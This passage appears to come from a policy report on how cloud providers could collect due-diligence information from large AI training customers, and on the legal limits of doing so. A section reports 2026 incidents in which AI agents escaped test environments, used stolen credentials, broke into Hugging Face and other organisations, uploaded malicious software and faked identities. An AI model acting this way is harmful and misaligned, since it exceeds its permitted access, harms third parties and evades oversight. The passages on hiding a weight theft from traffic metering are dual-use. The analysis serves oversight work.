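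The full report may be even more dangerous. It can contain prompts that got past a model's safeguards, working attacks on real software, or the steps of a biological procedure that the model explained correctly. A provider that collected such reports from all its large customers would hold all this material in one place. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised this problem in its September 2024 proposal for developers. According to the Federal Register notice, it called the developers' answers "extremely sensitive", promised to treat them as confidential, and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

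Evaluators have to protect the same material, and attackers have already tried to reach it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, thieves stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Each extra copy of a report gives attackers another place to look, so a provider that only needs to know an assessment exists is better off not holding a copy. Officials who need the findings can use the certificate to find out who has them.

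## Breaches and stolen model weights

Copying Company A's weights leaves the originals in place and the model working, so Company A may not learn of the theft unless someone notices the copying or the model turns up elsewhere. The provider's chance of detecting the theft depends on how the thief got in.

| Type of breach | Who would probably notice first | What Company A's provider would have |
|---|---|---|
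| Attack on the provider's own systems | The provider | Direct evidence from its own logs and alarms |
| Login with a stolen Company A password | Company A, or the provider if the login looks unusual | The time, the internet address and the amount of data that left |
| Copying by a Company A employee | Company A | An authorised login, and perhaps a record of outgoing data |
| Theft from another cloud or an office computer | Company A or the other cloud company | Nothing |

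The provider has the best evidence when someone attacks the systems it runs itself, such as the hypervisor, the storage or the tools its staff use to manage servers. It keeps the logs for these systems, so it doesn't have to rely on Company A to investigate what the intruder reached.

A cloud provider may still say little about the problems it finds. The Atlantic Council reports that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services when customers have nothing to fix. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would publish identifiers for critical flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical. The Council cites Oracle's handling of a 2025 incident as an example of how little a company can tell its customers when no rule requires more. It also warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may have less mature security operations and so may miss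 an attack.

The use of a stolen password is harder for the provider to recognise because its systems accept the login as valid. A login from an unfamiliar country would be suspicious, but an engineer on a business trip could trigger the same alarm. On a bare-metal server, the intruder then works inside an operating system that Company A controls.

In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company's own AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, made several logins of this kind. They found working credentials that other people had exposed on the internet and used them to enter four accounts at four online services. OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the services' owners. In two of the accounts the agents only read data, which leaves even less for a service to notice.

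An employee who steals weights may not need to break in. If Company A allows an engineer to make backups, the provider cannot tell whether the engineer is backing up the weights or stealing them. But Company A might know that the engineer resigned last week and had no reason to copy anything.

### What traffic records can show

A provider that meters outgoing data can often tell whether enough data left the cluster to include a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would take about 13 minutes. Company A's 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 11 minutes.

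A transfer like that should stand out on a cluster used only for training, which normally sends little data to the internet. But a thief could spread the terabyte over the 90-day rental, using about 1 million bits a second, or one ten-thousandth of the connection's capacity. Compressing the weights would reduce the traffic further.

Legitimate copies can also hide a stolen one. If Company A backs up its 800-gigabyte model to its own storage every day, it exports 72 terabytes over the rental, and a stolen copy would add about 1 percent to that total.

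The records are more useful for ruling out a theft. If only 5 gigabytes had left the cluster by day 80, a thief would have had to compress the model 160-fold to take all of it over that network, which is hard to do without damaging the model. The provider could then be fairly confident that no complete copy had left that way. It could no longer be confident of this after Company A itself exported the finished model.

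Metered traffic shows how much data left and which internet address received it, but not what the data was. Customers normally encrypt their transfers, so the provider can't tell a terabyte of weights from a terabyte of video. The address may not identify the thief either. In the July incident, the agents used one of the four accounts to relay their traffic and another to store data, so a record of where the data went could have led to an uninvolved user's account.

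A copy that stays within the same cloud may not appear in these records. Providers meter traffic mainly where they charge for it, which is often at the boundary between their network and the internet. A thief could open an account with Company A's provider, copy the weights into it and run the model there without sending the file across that boundary. The storage system may be able to log each file read, but customers often have to turn on detailed logs, and a thief with an administrator's password may be able to turn them off.

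### Who detected the incidents of 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations during tests of hacking ability. The agents were trying to complete the tests rather than steal weights, but the companies published unusually detailed accounts of who noticed what and when.

OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI later published a technical report, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled further dates from a talk the company gave at a security conference. Together with Hugging Face's own disclosure, they give this sequence:

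- May 26: during an earlier training run, agents gain indirect access to the internet.
- July 4: agents overload an internal OpenAI system and cause an outage. OpenAI cancels the credentials they had taken and fixes the flaw they had used.
- July 11: agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- July 13 to 15: at some point in these three days, Hugging Face detects the intrusion.
- July 16: Hugging Face announces it publicly.
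- July 17: OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. Willison puts this contact a day earlier.
- July 19: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
- July 20: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face replies that it has already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.
- July 21: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

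Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion two to four days after the first command, and OpenAI took nine days to link the intrusion to its own models. By then, eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack with its own software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company reconstructed the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. When it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it did not yet know who was responsible. The two companies identified the source only by comparing the credentials and account names each had found.

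No cloud provider appears to have noticed the breach first. Both companies used public cloud services, but Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's account of its initial response credit the companies' own monitoring. A provider that saw traffic between them could have assumed it was legitimate, since OpenAI was already a customer.

The agents used machines at Modal, a cloud provider that rents out computing power for AI, in their attack on Hugging Face. They got access through a customer's application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Modal stated that the code ran inside that customer's container, a sealed-off space for one customer's software, and that nobody had compromised the platform or the isolation between customers. It did not say in the statement when it noticed the activity. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the customer's involvement a week after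 OpenAI's announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Modal could vouch for its own platform, but the customer was responsible for securing the application.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest of them in April. It told its testing partner on July 27, tried to reach the three organisations the same day, and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic discovered the earliest intrusion about three months after it happened, and might have taken longer without OpenAI's announcement.

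In one of these incidents, an outside operator did act before Anthropic. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already downloaded and run it. Unlike a cloud provider, PyPI could inspect the package's contents and recognise that it was harmful.

On a single day in August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed more cases, including an agent that faked identities to plant malicious software and one that broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

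The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The reported requests went to the developers, which had the test records, rather than to their cloud providers.

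### The four-year question

Under the January 2024 proposal, Company A's provider would have been asked about breaches over the previous four years. Suppose Company A signs its contract with the provider on January 1, 2027, so the period starts in January 2023. Company A rented from one cloud company until the end of 2024, used servers in its own office during 2025, and rented from a second cloud company in 2026. Those two cloud companies may know of attacks on their own systems, but they probably owe Company A confidentiality and have little reason to answer a competitor's questions. Only Company A could list breaches for all four years, and only those it had discovered.

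In 2025, Company A might also have bought a start-up whose model weights were stolen in 2024. The proposal does not specify whether a customer's history includes the histories of companies it has acquired.

Even for a returning customer, the provider might lack the relevant records. If Company A had closed an earlier account with the same provider in mid-2024, the proposal's two-year retention period would have let the provider delete that account's login records by mid-2026. The provider would then have to answer a question about 2023 and 2024 without records that might have shown someone using a stolen password.

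If the report is due before training starts, the answer can cover only Company A's older models and code, not the model that prompted the question.

Suppose a thief then copies the new model on day 80. In the text AGORA reproduces, the duty to file a correction applies to reports that were "inaccurate when filed", and this one was accurate. Under a separate clause, statements to the department remain in effect until the filer notifies it otherwise. Officials might argue that this requires an update, but the proposal does not make that explicit. The bureau could also ask a follow-up question if it had a reason to. The report would therefore cover four years before the new model existed, but might never mention a theft during the 90 days when the provider was best placed to detect one.

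From its own evidence, the provider could certify at most that it had detected no attack on its systems that reached Company A's data since the account opened.

### What counts as a breach of major concern

The question covers access to weights or source code, as well as "other damages of major concern". The proposal does not define that phrase, and several plausible events are borderline cases.

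| Event | Access to weights or source code? | Other damage of major concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a restricted model but cannot copy it | Probably not | Arguable |
| An intruder obtains a key to the stored weights, with no sign of having used it | Only if the ability to read them counts as access | Arguable |
| A thief copies an old model that Company A was about to publish | Yes | No |
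| A thief takes a red-team report containing working attacks | No | Probably |
| Company A's agents break into another company during a test | Not to Company A's own | Only if harm to others counts |

Something like the first of these events happened in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected companies because of its hacking ability. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems,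 as The Next Web reported.

A provider that read the question narrowly could leave this incident out, because people who send requests to a model do not gain access to its weights. But they could use abilities that the developer considered too dangerous for general release, which seems to be the kind of harm the question is about. The theft from Mercor is even harder to classify. It happened at a third company and mattered to Anthropic only because it later helped someone else get in.

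In the most serious of Anthropic's test incidents, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of another organisation's data. That organisation suffered a breach, but Anthropic lost no weights or code. A provider hosting Anthropic would have nothing to report if "damages" means only harm to the customer. If it means harm to anyone, the provider would have to report an incident on systems it may never have heard of.

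The wording thus definitely covers the theft of an old model that was about to become public, but may not cover the use of a dangerous one. A provider worried about the penalty for an incomplete report would probably list everything it had heard of, while another might list only thefts of weights and code. Officials could not tell from the two reports which customer had worse security.

### Policies, practice and audits

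The proposal also includes questions about policies for protecting weights. These policies are easier to collect because they are documents that Company A can hand over. A policy might state that only ten employees can read the weights, that the company encrypts every copy, and that it logs each time somebody opens one. The provider can confirm that it received the document, and in some managed services it can check whether encryption is on. Somebody has to examine Company A's systems to find out how many people can actually read the weights.

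In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions told Claude that the test machines had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew this until the July review. Anyone who had read only the description of the test would have believed that the environment was closed. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped expose the problem sooner.

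Developers can also lose track of where their weights are in use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down a family of internal models and locked away their weights, and it reported that this was complete by July 23. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version, which it had missed even though it was searching its own systems during an emergency. A cloud provider relying on a written list of storage locations would have had little chance of finding that copy.

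Security certifications and audit reports provide limited evidence of a company's security practices. Two of the most common are ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an accredited body has found that a company's management of information security meets an international standard. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as restricting access and reviewing logs. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year, and describes the auditor's tests and any failures found.

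The company chooses which systems the assessment covers, so Company A could obtain a genuine SOC 2 report on its public chatbot while leaving out the research cluster that holds its unreleased models. A Type 2 report also covers a fixed period, so one for the year to June 30 provides no evidence about a rental that starts in October. Auditors often exclude the cloud provider's part of the system and refer readers to the provider's own report. Anyone assessing Company A's security on rented servers would then need both reports, and would need to check that together they cover every important control.

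Neither kind of assessment certifies that no theft has occurred. An auditor typically tests a sample, such as 25 of the year's changes to employees' permissions, and does not search the whole system for intruders. For breaches, the most useful part is usually the test of logging. If Company A logged every read of its weights and someone reviewed the logs, its statement that it knows of no theft is some evidence that none occurred. Without those logs, Company A could sincerely make the same statement even after a theft, because it had no way to detect one.

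## How providers could collect the rest, and what the law allows

Cloud providers would have to ask their customers for most of the information about training data, test results and past thefts. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) expects providers to need new procedures for this and to rely largely on customers' own reports about red-teaming and breaches. Those reports will be more useful if the provider asks early, gets the answers in writing and compares them with its own records.

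### A procedure for large customers

Detailed questions make sense only for customers that rent a lot of computing power. In 2023 a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies such as cloud providers and web hosts. But the committee was considering hackers with cheap accounts, not developers renting thousands of chips.

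For large customers, the procedure could have seven steps:

1. The provider calculates from each order whether the customer could reach the reporting threshold.
2. If so, it sends the customer a short list of questions before signing the contract.
3. A senior officer of the customer signs and dates the answers, after asking the staff responsible for training, testing and security.
4. The customer promises to correct any answer that stops being true, within five working days for example.
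5. The provider's software compares the answers with bookings, logins, power readings and network traffic.
6. If they disagree, an employee asks the customer to explain.
7. If the explanation is missing or false, the provider refuses more chips or suspends the account.

Some customers start small and add chips later, so the provider has to repeat the calculation. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. For Company A and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the warnings would come after about 43 and 69 days if the provider assumed 34 percent utilisation, or after about 15 and 23 days if it assumed that the chips always ran at top speed. The second assumption gives staff more time but produces warnings about many customers that never get near the threshold.

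The January 2024 proposal might never have led to a report of a theft on day 80 of the rental. This contract's duty to correct answers would fill that gap by requiring Company A to tell the provider within days of discovering the theft.

Egan and Heim list several changes that a provider could watch for without reading a customer's files. The table applies them to Company A.

| Company A's answer | What the provider's records show | Follow-up question |
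|---|---|---|
| It needs 40,000 chips for one project | On day 30 it asks for 20,000 more | What has changed in the project? |
| It will run a chatbot | Steady load and little outside traffic for two weeks | Are you training a model? |
| All its staff work in France | Most administrators log in from another country | Who are they, and who employs them? |
| It will keep its data in Europe | Large transfers go to a country it did not mention | What are you sending, and to whom? |

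Each of these has innocent explanations. Company A pays about $1.9 million a day to rent its chips, so mistakenly suspending it for a week would waste more than $13 million and delay the training. The provider should usually ask questions first, then refuse additional chips, and suspend the account only if Company A has lied about something important or won't identify who is using the machines. Egan and Heim would also cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks.

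A government could order a suspension. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal included "special measures" that would let the Commerce Department, after an investigation, prohibit or restrict the accounts of foreign persons with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or of customers in a country that was a significant source of such activity. A provider acting on an order has less reason to fear a lawsuit from Company A than one acting on its own suspicion.

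### Questions for Company A

The questions should ask for facts that Company A already has and can state briefly. A provider could write them like this:

1. Who owns or controls your company, and where does the money for this contract come from?
2. Will anyone outside your company use these chips? If so, who, and how many chips will they use?
3. What will you use the chips for?
4. If you plan to train a model, how many weights will it have, how much data will it learn from, and how many operations do you expect the training to take? Will you start from an existing model?
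5. When will the training start and finish? Have you done any of it on other chips, or do you plan to?
6. In general terms, where does your training data come from? Have you deliberately included material about making biological weapons or breaking into computers?
7. Has anyone tested this model for dangerous abilities? Who tested it, which version did they test, and who has the full report?
8. In the past four years, has anyone opened or copied your model weights or source code without permission, as far as you know?
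9. Do you record each time someone opens the weights? Who checks those records?
10. Whom can we call at any hour if we see something suspicious on your account?
11. Which of these answers may we give to the US government?

Company A should be free to answer "we don't know" or "we would rather not say", and the provider should record that answer verbatim. A company that can only answer yes or no will probably write "no" if it has never looked. The answer about logging helps a reader interpret the answer about theft.

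The weight given to a refusal should depend on the question. Company A has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its data sources secret, but it is hard to think of a good reason for refusing to name its owners.

The provider also has to ask again about tests and thefts at the end of the rental, when there is a finished model to test or steal.

New customers can accept these terms when they sign. SIIA says that providers would have to renegotiate existing customers' contracts, which probably don't provide for such questions.

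### How far the comparison with banks holds

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking. American banks must identify their customers and the people who own them, assess each customer's risk, apply enhanced due diligence to the riskier ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Enhanced due diligence would suit Company A, since banks and cloud providers have similar questions about shell companies and sources of money. A company that large has probably already collected most of the documents for its own bank.

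Regulators did little to enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. A developer could similarly divide its training among several cloud companies.

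Providers could look for such customers by comparing their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This could reduce the antitrust risk of sharing information about customers. American competition authorities have already said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to be an antitrust problem.

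The comparison fails for information that a provider cannot observe. A bank counts a customer's $50,000 cash deposit and records it in its own ledger, but when Company A declares that its red team found nothing dangerous, the provider has only the declaration. ITIF, an American technology think tank, makes the same objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, saying that banks' reports are useful because banks see the content of transactions, while cloud companies generally have no access to their customers' content. The objection is much weaker for chip-hours, which the provider counts as reliably as a bank counts cash.

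Banks also have legal and institutional support that cloud providers lack. ITIF notes that the Bank Secrecy Act protects banks from liability for the reports they file, and that cloud providers have no such protection. A Treasury agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, receives banks' reports and investigates them. Its 2024 budget request was $229 million, including 350 staff. The Commerce Department expected to need two full-time employees to monitor compliance with the cloud proposal, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. Two people could perhaps read reports on a few dozen developers, but they could not investigate many of them.

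### When the customer is a reseller

Suppose Company A rents its chips from a reseller in Singapore, which rents them from the American provider. The provider's contract and bills name only the reseller. The provider's meters still show 40,000 chips working together, but it may not know that the job belongs to Company A.

Under the January 2024 proposal, an American provider would have had to make its foreign resellers verify their own customers. If a reseller failed to do this and did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether it is making an honest effort.

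Resellers also have a commercial reason to withhold customer information. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition describes it as one of resellers' most closely guarded assets. If the Singapore company gave its customer list to the American provider, the provider could sell to those customers directly at a lower price.

The proposal may not fully cover longer chains of resellers. It defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person that has an account with an American provider and uses it to supply others. If the Singapore company rented to a second reseller, which then rented to Company A, the second reseller would have no account with the American provider, so a literal reading of the definition would exclude it. The Singapore company would have to identify the second reseller as its customer, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to identify Company A.

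In at least one case, outsiders used records from the customer's side of the transaction to learn who was using restricted chips. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, gained remote access through AWS to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips that Chinese organisations could not buy directly. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that this became known only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The article does not make clear whether the university used a reseller or how much AWS knew. The rental was probably lawful under the export rules of the time.

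Providers could deal with long chains of resellers by putting the same terms into every contract. The American provider would require the Singapore company to put the questions to any customer that rents more than a set number of chips, and to make its own resellers do the same. About 760 H100s would be a convenient number because it is roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. To protect its customer list, the reseller could give the provider only a reference number and the size and dates of each large rental, and disclose the customer's name only to officials who ask for it. The provider could check the size and dates against its own records, but it would still depend on the reseller for the name.

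### Why a provider might prefer not to ask

Asking questions can make a provider's legal position worse. Under the January 2024 proposal, the duty to report depended on what the provider knew. If Company A answered that it would train a reportable model, the provider would have to file a certified report and would risk a large penalty if it got something wrong. A competitor that asked nothing might avoid both the report and the risk, and also win the contract.

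Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as having it. The doctrine is harder to apply when the signs are weaker than an order for 40,000 linked chips, because officials have to show that the provider suspected something and chose not to confirm it. A provider that uses its power readings only to find broken machines may never have suspected anything.

Officials can publish a list of red flags, which are warning signs that a company must follow up. A provider that ignored one would then find it harder to claim that it didn't know what to look for. The proposal already used the term in its programme against hacking, and gave a suspicious identity document as one example. Egan and Heim's list of high-risk customers includes signs that are more useful for AI, such as funding from an unclear source or a request for much more computing power than the leading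 models need.

A simpler rule would base the duty to ask on the size of the order. Every provider would then have to ask the same questions of every customer whose order exceeded the limit, and a provider that didn't ask would break the rule regardless of what it knew. Competitors would gain nothing by asking less.

Providers would also need some protection when a customer lies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wants them to be able to rely on a customer's certification about its model. It cites an American rule on television captions as a precedent. That rule lets distributors rely on certificates from programme makers unless they know, or should have known, that a certificate is false.

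The rule needs the words "should have known." If Company A certifies that it is simulating the weather, but the provider's own readings show weeks of training, the provider should lose its protection. The rule would also have to require the provider to check those readings. Otherwise, providers would be legally safest if they collected signed forms and never checked them.

Egan and Heim add that a government could reward employees who report violations. Engineers who maintain a cluster may know what it is running even if their managers have avoided finding out.

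### The Stored Communications Act

The most specific legal objection to the 2024 proposal comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what online companies can disclose about their customers. SIIA, BSA and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) all make the argument. Its steps are:

1. The Act covers companies that provide remote computing or electronic communications services, and cloud providers are such companies.
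2. It forbids them to give a government "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber or customer" unless an exception applies.
3. The proposed reports consist of such information.
4. A government can normally get basic subscriber records with a subpoena, other records with a court order, and the contents of communications with a warrant. The proposal required reports without any of these.
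5. No other exception covers a routine report.
6. A regulation cannot override a law passed by Congress.

If all six are right, Company A's provider could not lawfully file the report. The Global Network Initiative, which campaigns for privacy and free expression, complained that the Commerce Department had not explained how to reconcile its proposal with the Act. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven trade associations asked for clarification.

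The argument is strongest for the customer's identity. BSA finds that the proposal and the Act list nearly the same details: name, address, telephone number, means of payment, internet addresses and times of use. These are also the details a provider is most likely to have on file. BSA says the provider would need at least a court order for information about the training run, and a warrant for anything that revealed the substance of a communication.

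The claim that no exception applies is more doubtful, because the Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent. BSA and ITIF both mention this exception, but neither explains why a contract could not provide that consent. Company A could agree in writing that its provider may give the Commerce Department its account details, its total chip-hours and the answers it has marked as shareable. Company A has lawyers and is negotiating a contract worth about $173 million, so it should understand the clause.

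Consent has limits, though. If every American provider must insist on the clause, Company A might argue that it had no real choice. It might also withdraw its consent halfway through the rental, so the contract would have to specify what happens then. And if Company A rents through a reseller, the reseller's signature may not be enough to release information about Company A, so each company in the chain would need to sign.

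Congress could settle the matter by adding an exception to the Act. Without one, the department could subpoena basic subscriber records where a statute authorises it, but not the details of training. BSA would prefer that customers report to the government themselves and that the provider check only that they have done so.

SIIA also claims that continuously logging the internet addresses from which foreign customers connect would be illegal without a court order, because it would amount to using a "pen register", a device that records whom someone communicates with. This seems less convincing, since providers already log these addresses for security. A rule requiring them to keep those logs longer would involve no new recording.

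The department's authority to make such rules at all is also disputed. The proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate certain foreign transactions during a national emergency. The emergency over foreign cyberattacks dates from 2015, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that the law does not cover purely domestic business, yet providers would have to check all their customers to find the foreign ones. It also argues that the law does not allow the president to regulate information crossing borders. The objection about domestic business would not help Company A, which is foreign, and a scheme limited to very large customers would affect far fewer Americans.

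### Searches and compelled speech

Congress can amend the Stored Communications Act, but constitutional limits are harder to remove. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines two of them: the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of speech.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and anyone acting as its agent. A company that examines its own systems for its own purposes is not an agent, but it may become one if the government forces it to search or if it searches mainly to help the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court therefore held that Google had not acted as the government's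 agent when it scanned users' files. Lu thinks the January 2024 proposal would pass the same test because it required providers to report only the training they knew about.

That may be too generous to the proposal, which also required providers to describe each year the tools they used to detect covered training runs. Remedies for wilful ignorance conflict with limits on government searches, because the more a government does to make providers investigate their customers, the more those investigations resemble government searches.

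Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), partly because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and purchases of computing power the same way, but to protect encrypted data. A provider could therefore compare Company A's answers with its bills at little legal risk. A provider that installed new sensors only because a regulator told it to would be in a weaker position, since it could not call the readings ordinary business records. Officials would probably need a warrant to make a provider decrypt Company A's files.

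Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has examined. If a program flags Company A's job as training, the provider should therefore have an employee review the measurements before sending anything to the government.

Courts also disagree about whether accepting a company's terms of service is consent to a search. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court distinguished between a policy that mentioned law enforcement only in passing and one that clearly told users the company would help the police. A clause that lists exactly which facts the provider will disclose should therefore be stronger evidence of consent than a general statement that the provider complies with the law.

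Company A may not be able to rely on the Fourth Amendment in any case. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad from a search by American agents. That holding does not cover data on a server in Texas, but a foreign company with no other connection to the United States may not have the same protection as an American one.

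The First Amendment argument belongs to the provider, because the government would be making the provider speak. Courts usually allow the government to require businesses to disclose facts if the information is uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A statement that 40,000 H100s worked on one job for 80 days should qualify. Lu expects courts to be stricter if the provider has to judge something, such as whether Company A's model could help hackers. The government could avoid this problem by asking the provider to pass on Company A's answers without assessing them.

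Courts would be strictest if the government required a provider to write software that could break its customers' encryption. Some American courts have treated computer code as speech, although others protect it only when it expresses ideas. The FBI tried to make Apple write such software for one iPhone in 2016, but got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Lu argues that a tool for opening every customer's data would be far too broad for finding a few dangerous models. She recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures, and concedes that this makes them less useful to a regulator.

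### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only information about people, so it does not apply to much of what a regulator wants to know about Company A, such as the number of chips it rents or the size of its model. The GDPR does cover the names and addresses of the company's owners, and usually the internet addresses and login times of its engineers.

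If Company A is in Paris, its provider will need a lawful ground for collecting these personal details and sending them to Washington. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American regulation is not enough by itself. The engineers' consent would also be a weak ground, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The provider might argue that it has a legitimate interest in complying with American law. That argument would be easier to make if the provider reported only the owners and the person who signed the declaration, leaving out the engineers' logins unless officials were investigating a particular incident.

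The Bureau of Industry and Security responded briefly to such concerns in 2024. It said it had tried to make the proposal consistent with international obligations, either because the information was not protected or because an exemption applied. It did not say which reason applied to which items, so a provider could not tell which one covered its customers' login records.

SIIA and CCIA also feared that a new reporting duty would raise doubts about the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which many companies send personal data across the Atlantic. The EU's highest court struck down an earlier agreement over American officials' access to Europeans' data. Allison and Triolo report that a group of AI experts in France told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' development of AI. Reports on a few dozen large companies would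 probably be less contentious than identity checks on every foreign customer.

Providers and regulators also disagree about how long to keep the records. The bureau proposed keeping them for two years after an account closes. BSA suggested no more than 90 days, because old records attract thieves and European law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. But Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its models' 2026 intrusions, so under a 90-day limit the evidence of a breach could be gone by the time anyone looks for it. A provider could keep the login records of its few largest customers for two years and delete everyone else's sooner.

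### What it would cost

Published estimates of the cost vary enormously, mostly because they describe different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | Checking one customer's identity, in 20 minutes | The Commerce Department, as cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
| $500 to $4,500 | One customer review at a bank | A 2022 survey of banks, cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
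| More than $1 million | Setting up identity checks at a smaller provider | One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
| $2.5 billion a year | Identity checks across the American industry | SIIA |

SIIA calculated that American banks spent $25 billion, or about 5.2 percent of their revenue, on customer checks in 2019. It got its figure by applying that percentage to the $48.6 billion revenue of the American cloud infrastructure industry. This assumes that cloud companies would spend as large a share of their revenue on checks as banks do, which is doubtful because banks check millions of ordinary customers and monitor individual payments. The estimate also covers identity checks on all foreign customers and has no separate figure for AI training reports.

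The department's $39 looks far too low for a customer like Company A, because nobody can trace a foreign company's owners, confirm where its money comes from and read its answers about training in 20 minutes. But even if the provider spent $450,000 on Company A, a hundred times the highest figure in the bank survey, that would be about 0.3 percent of the contract. The $1 million for setting up a programme would add another 0.6 percent, and the provider could spread it over all its large customers.

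Small providers would find the fixed cost harder to bear. A threshold based on order size would exempt most of them, since few can supply a cluster large enough for a reportable run.

### Whether customers would go elsewhere

SIIA, BSA, ITIF and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition all warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. This is plausible, because a French company that has to describe its training plans to the US government has a reason to look for a provider that doesn't require this. But the four groups gave no figures to support their prediction, and all except ITIF represent companies that would have to comply.

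Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warned in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that reporting rules for American providers alone could push both honest and malicious developers towards foreign ones. They supported the identity checks but advised the bureau to postpone the AI reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules.

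The size of the American industry makes customers less likely to leave its providers suddenly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. Few other suppliers could provide a developer with 40,000 linked chips on a particular date, but more could provide 4,000. If governments lowered the reporting threshold to 10²⁵ operations, they would therefore include more of the customers that could most easily leave.

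A customer can no longer avoid every American rule by leaving an American provider, because the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres abroad. But that rule would not affect Company A if its parent were in Paris. The company could then move to a provider outside the United States and answer none of the 11 questions, unless that provider's government had similar rules.

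## Reporting by developers, and the provider as a check

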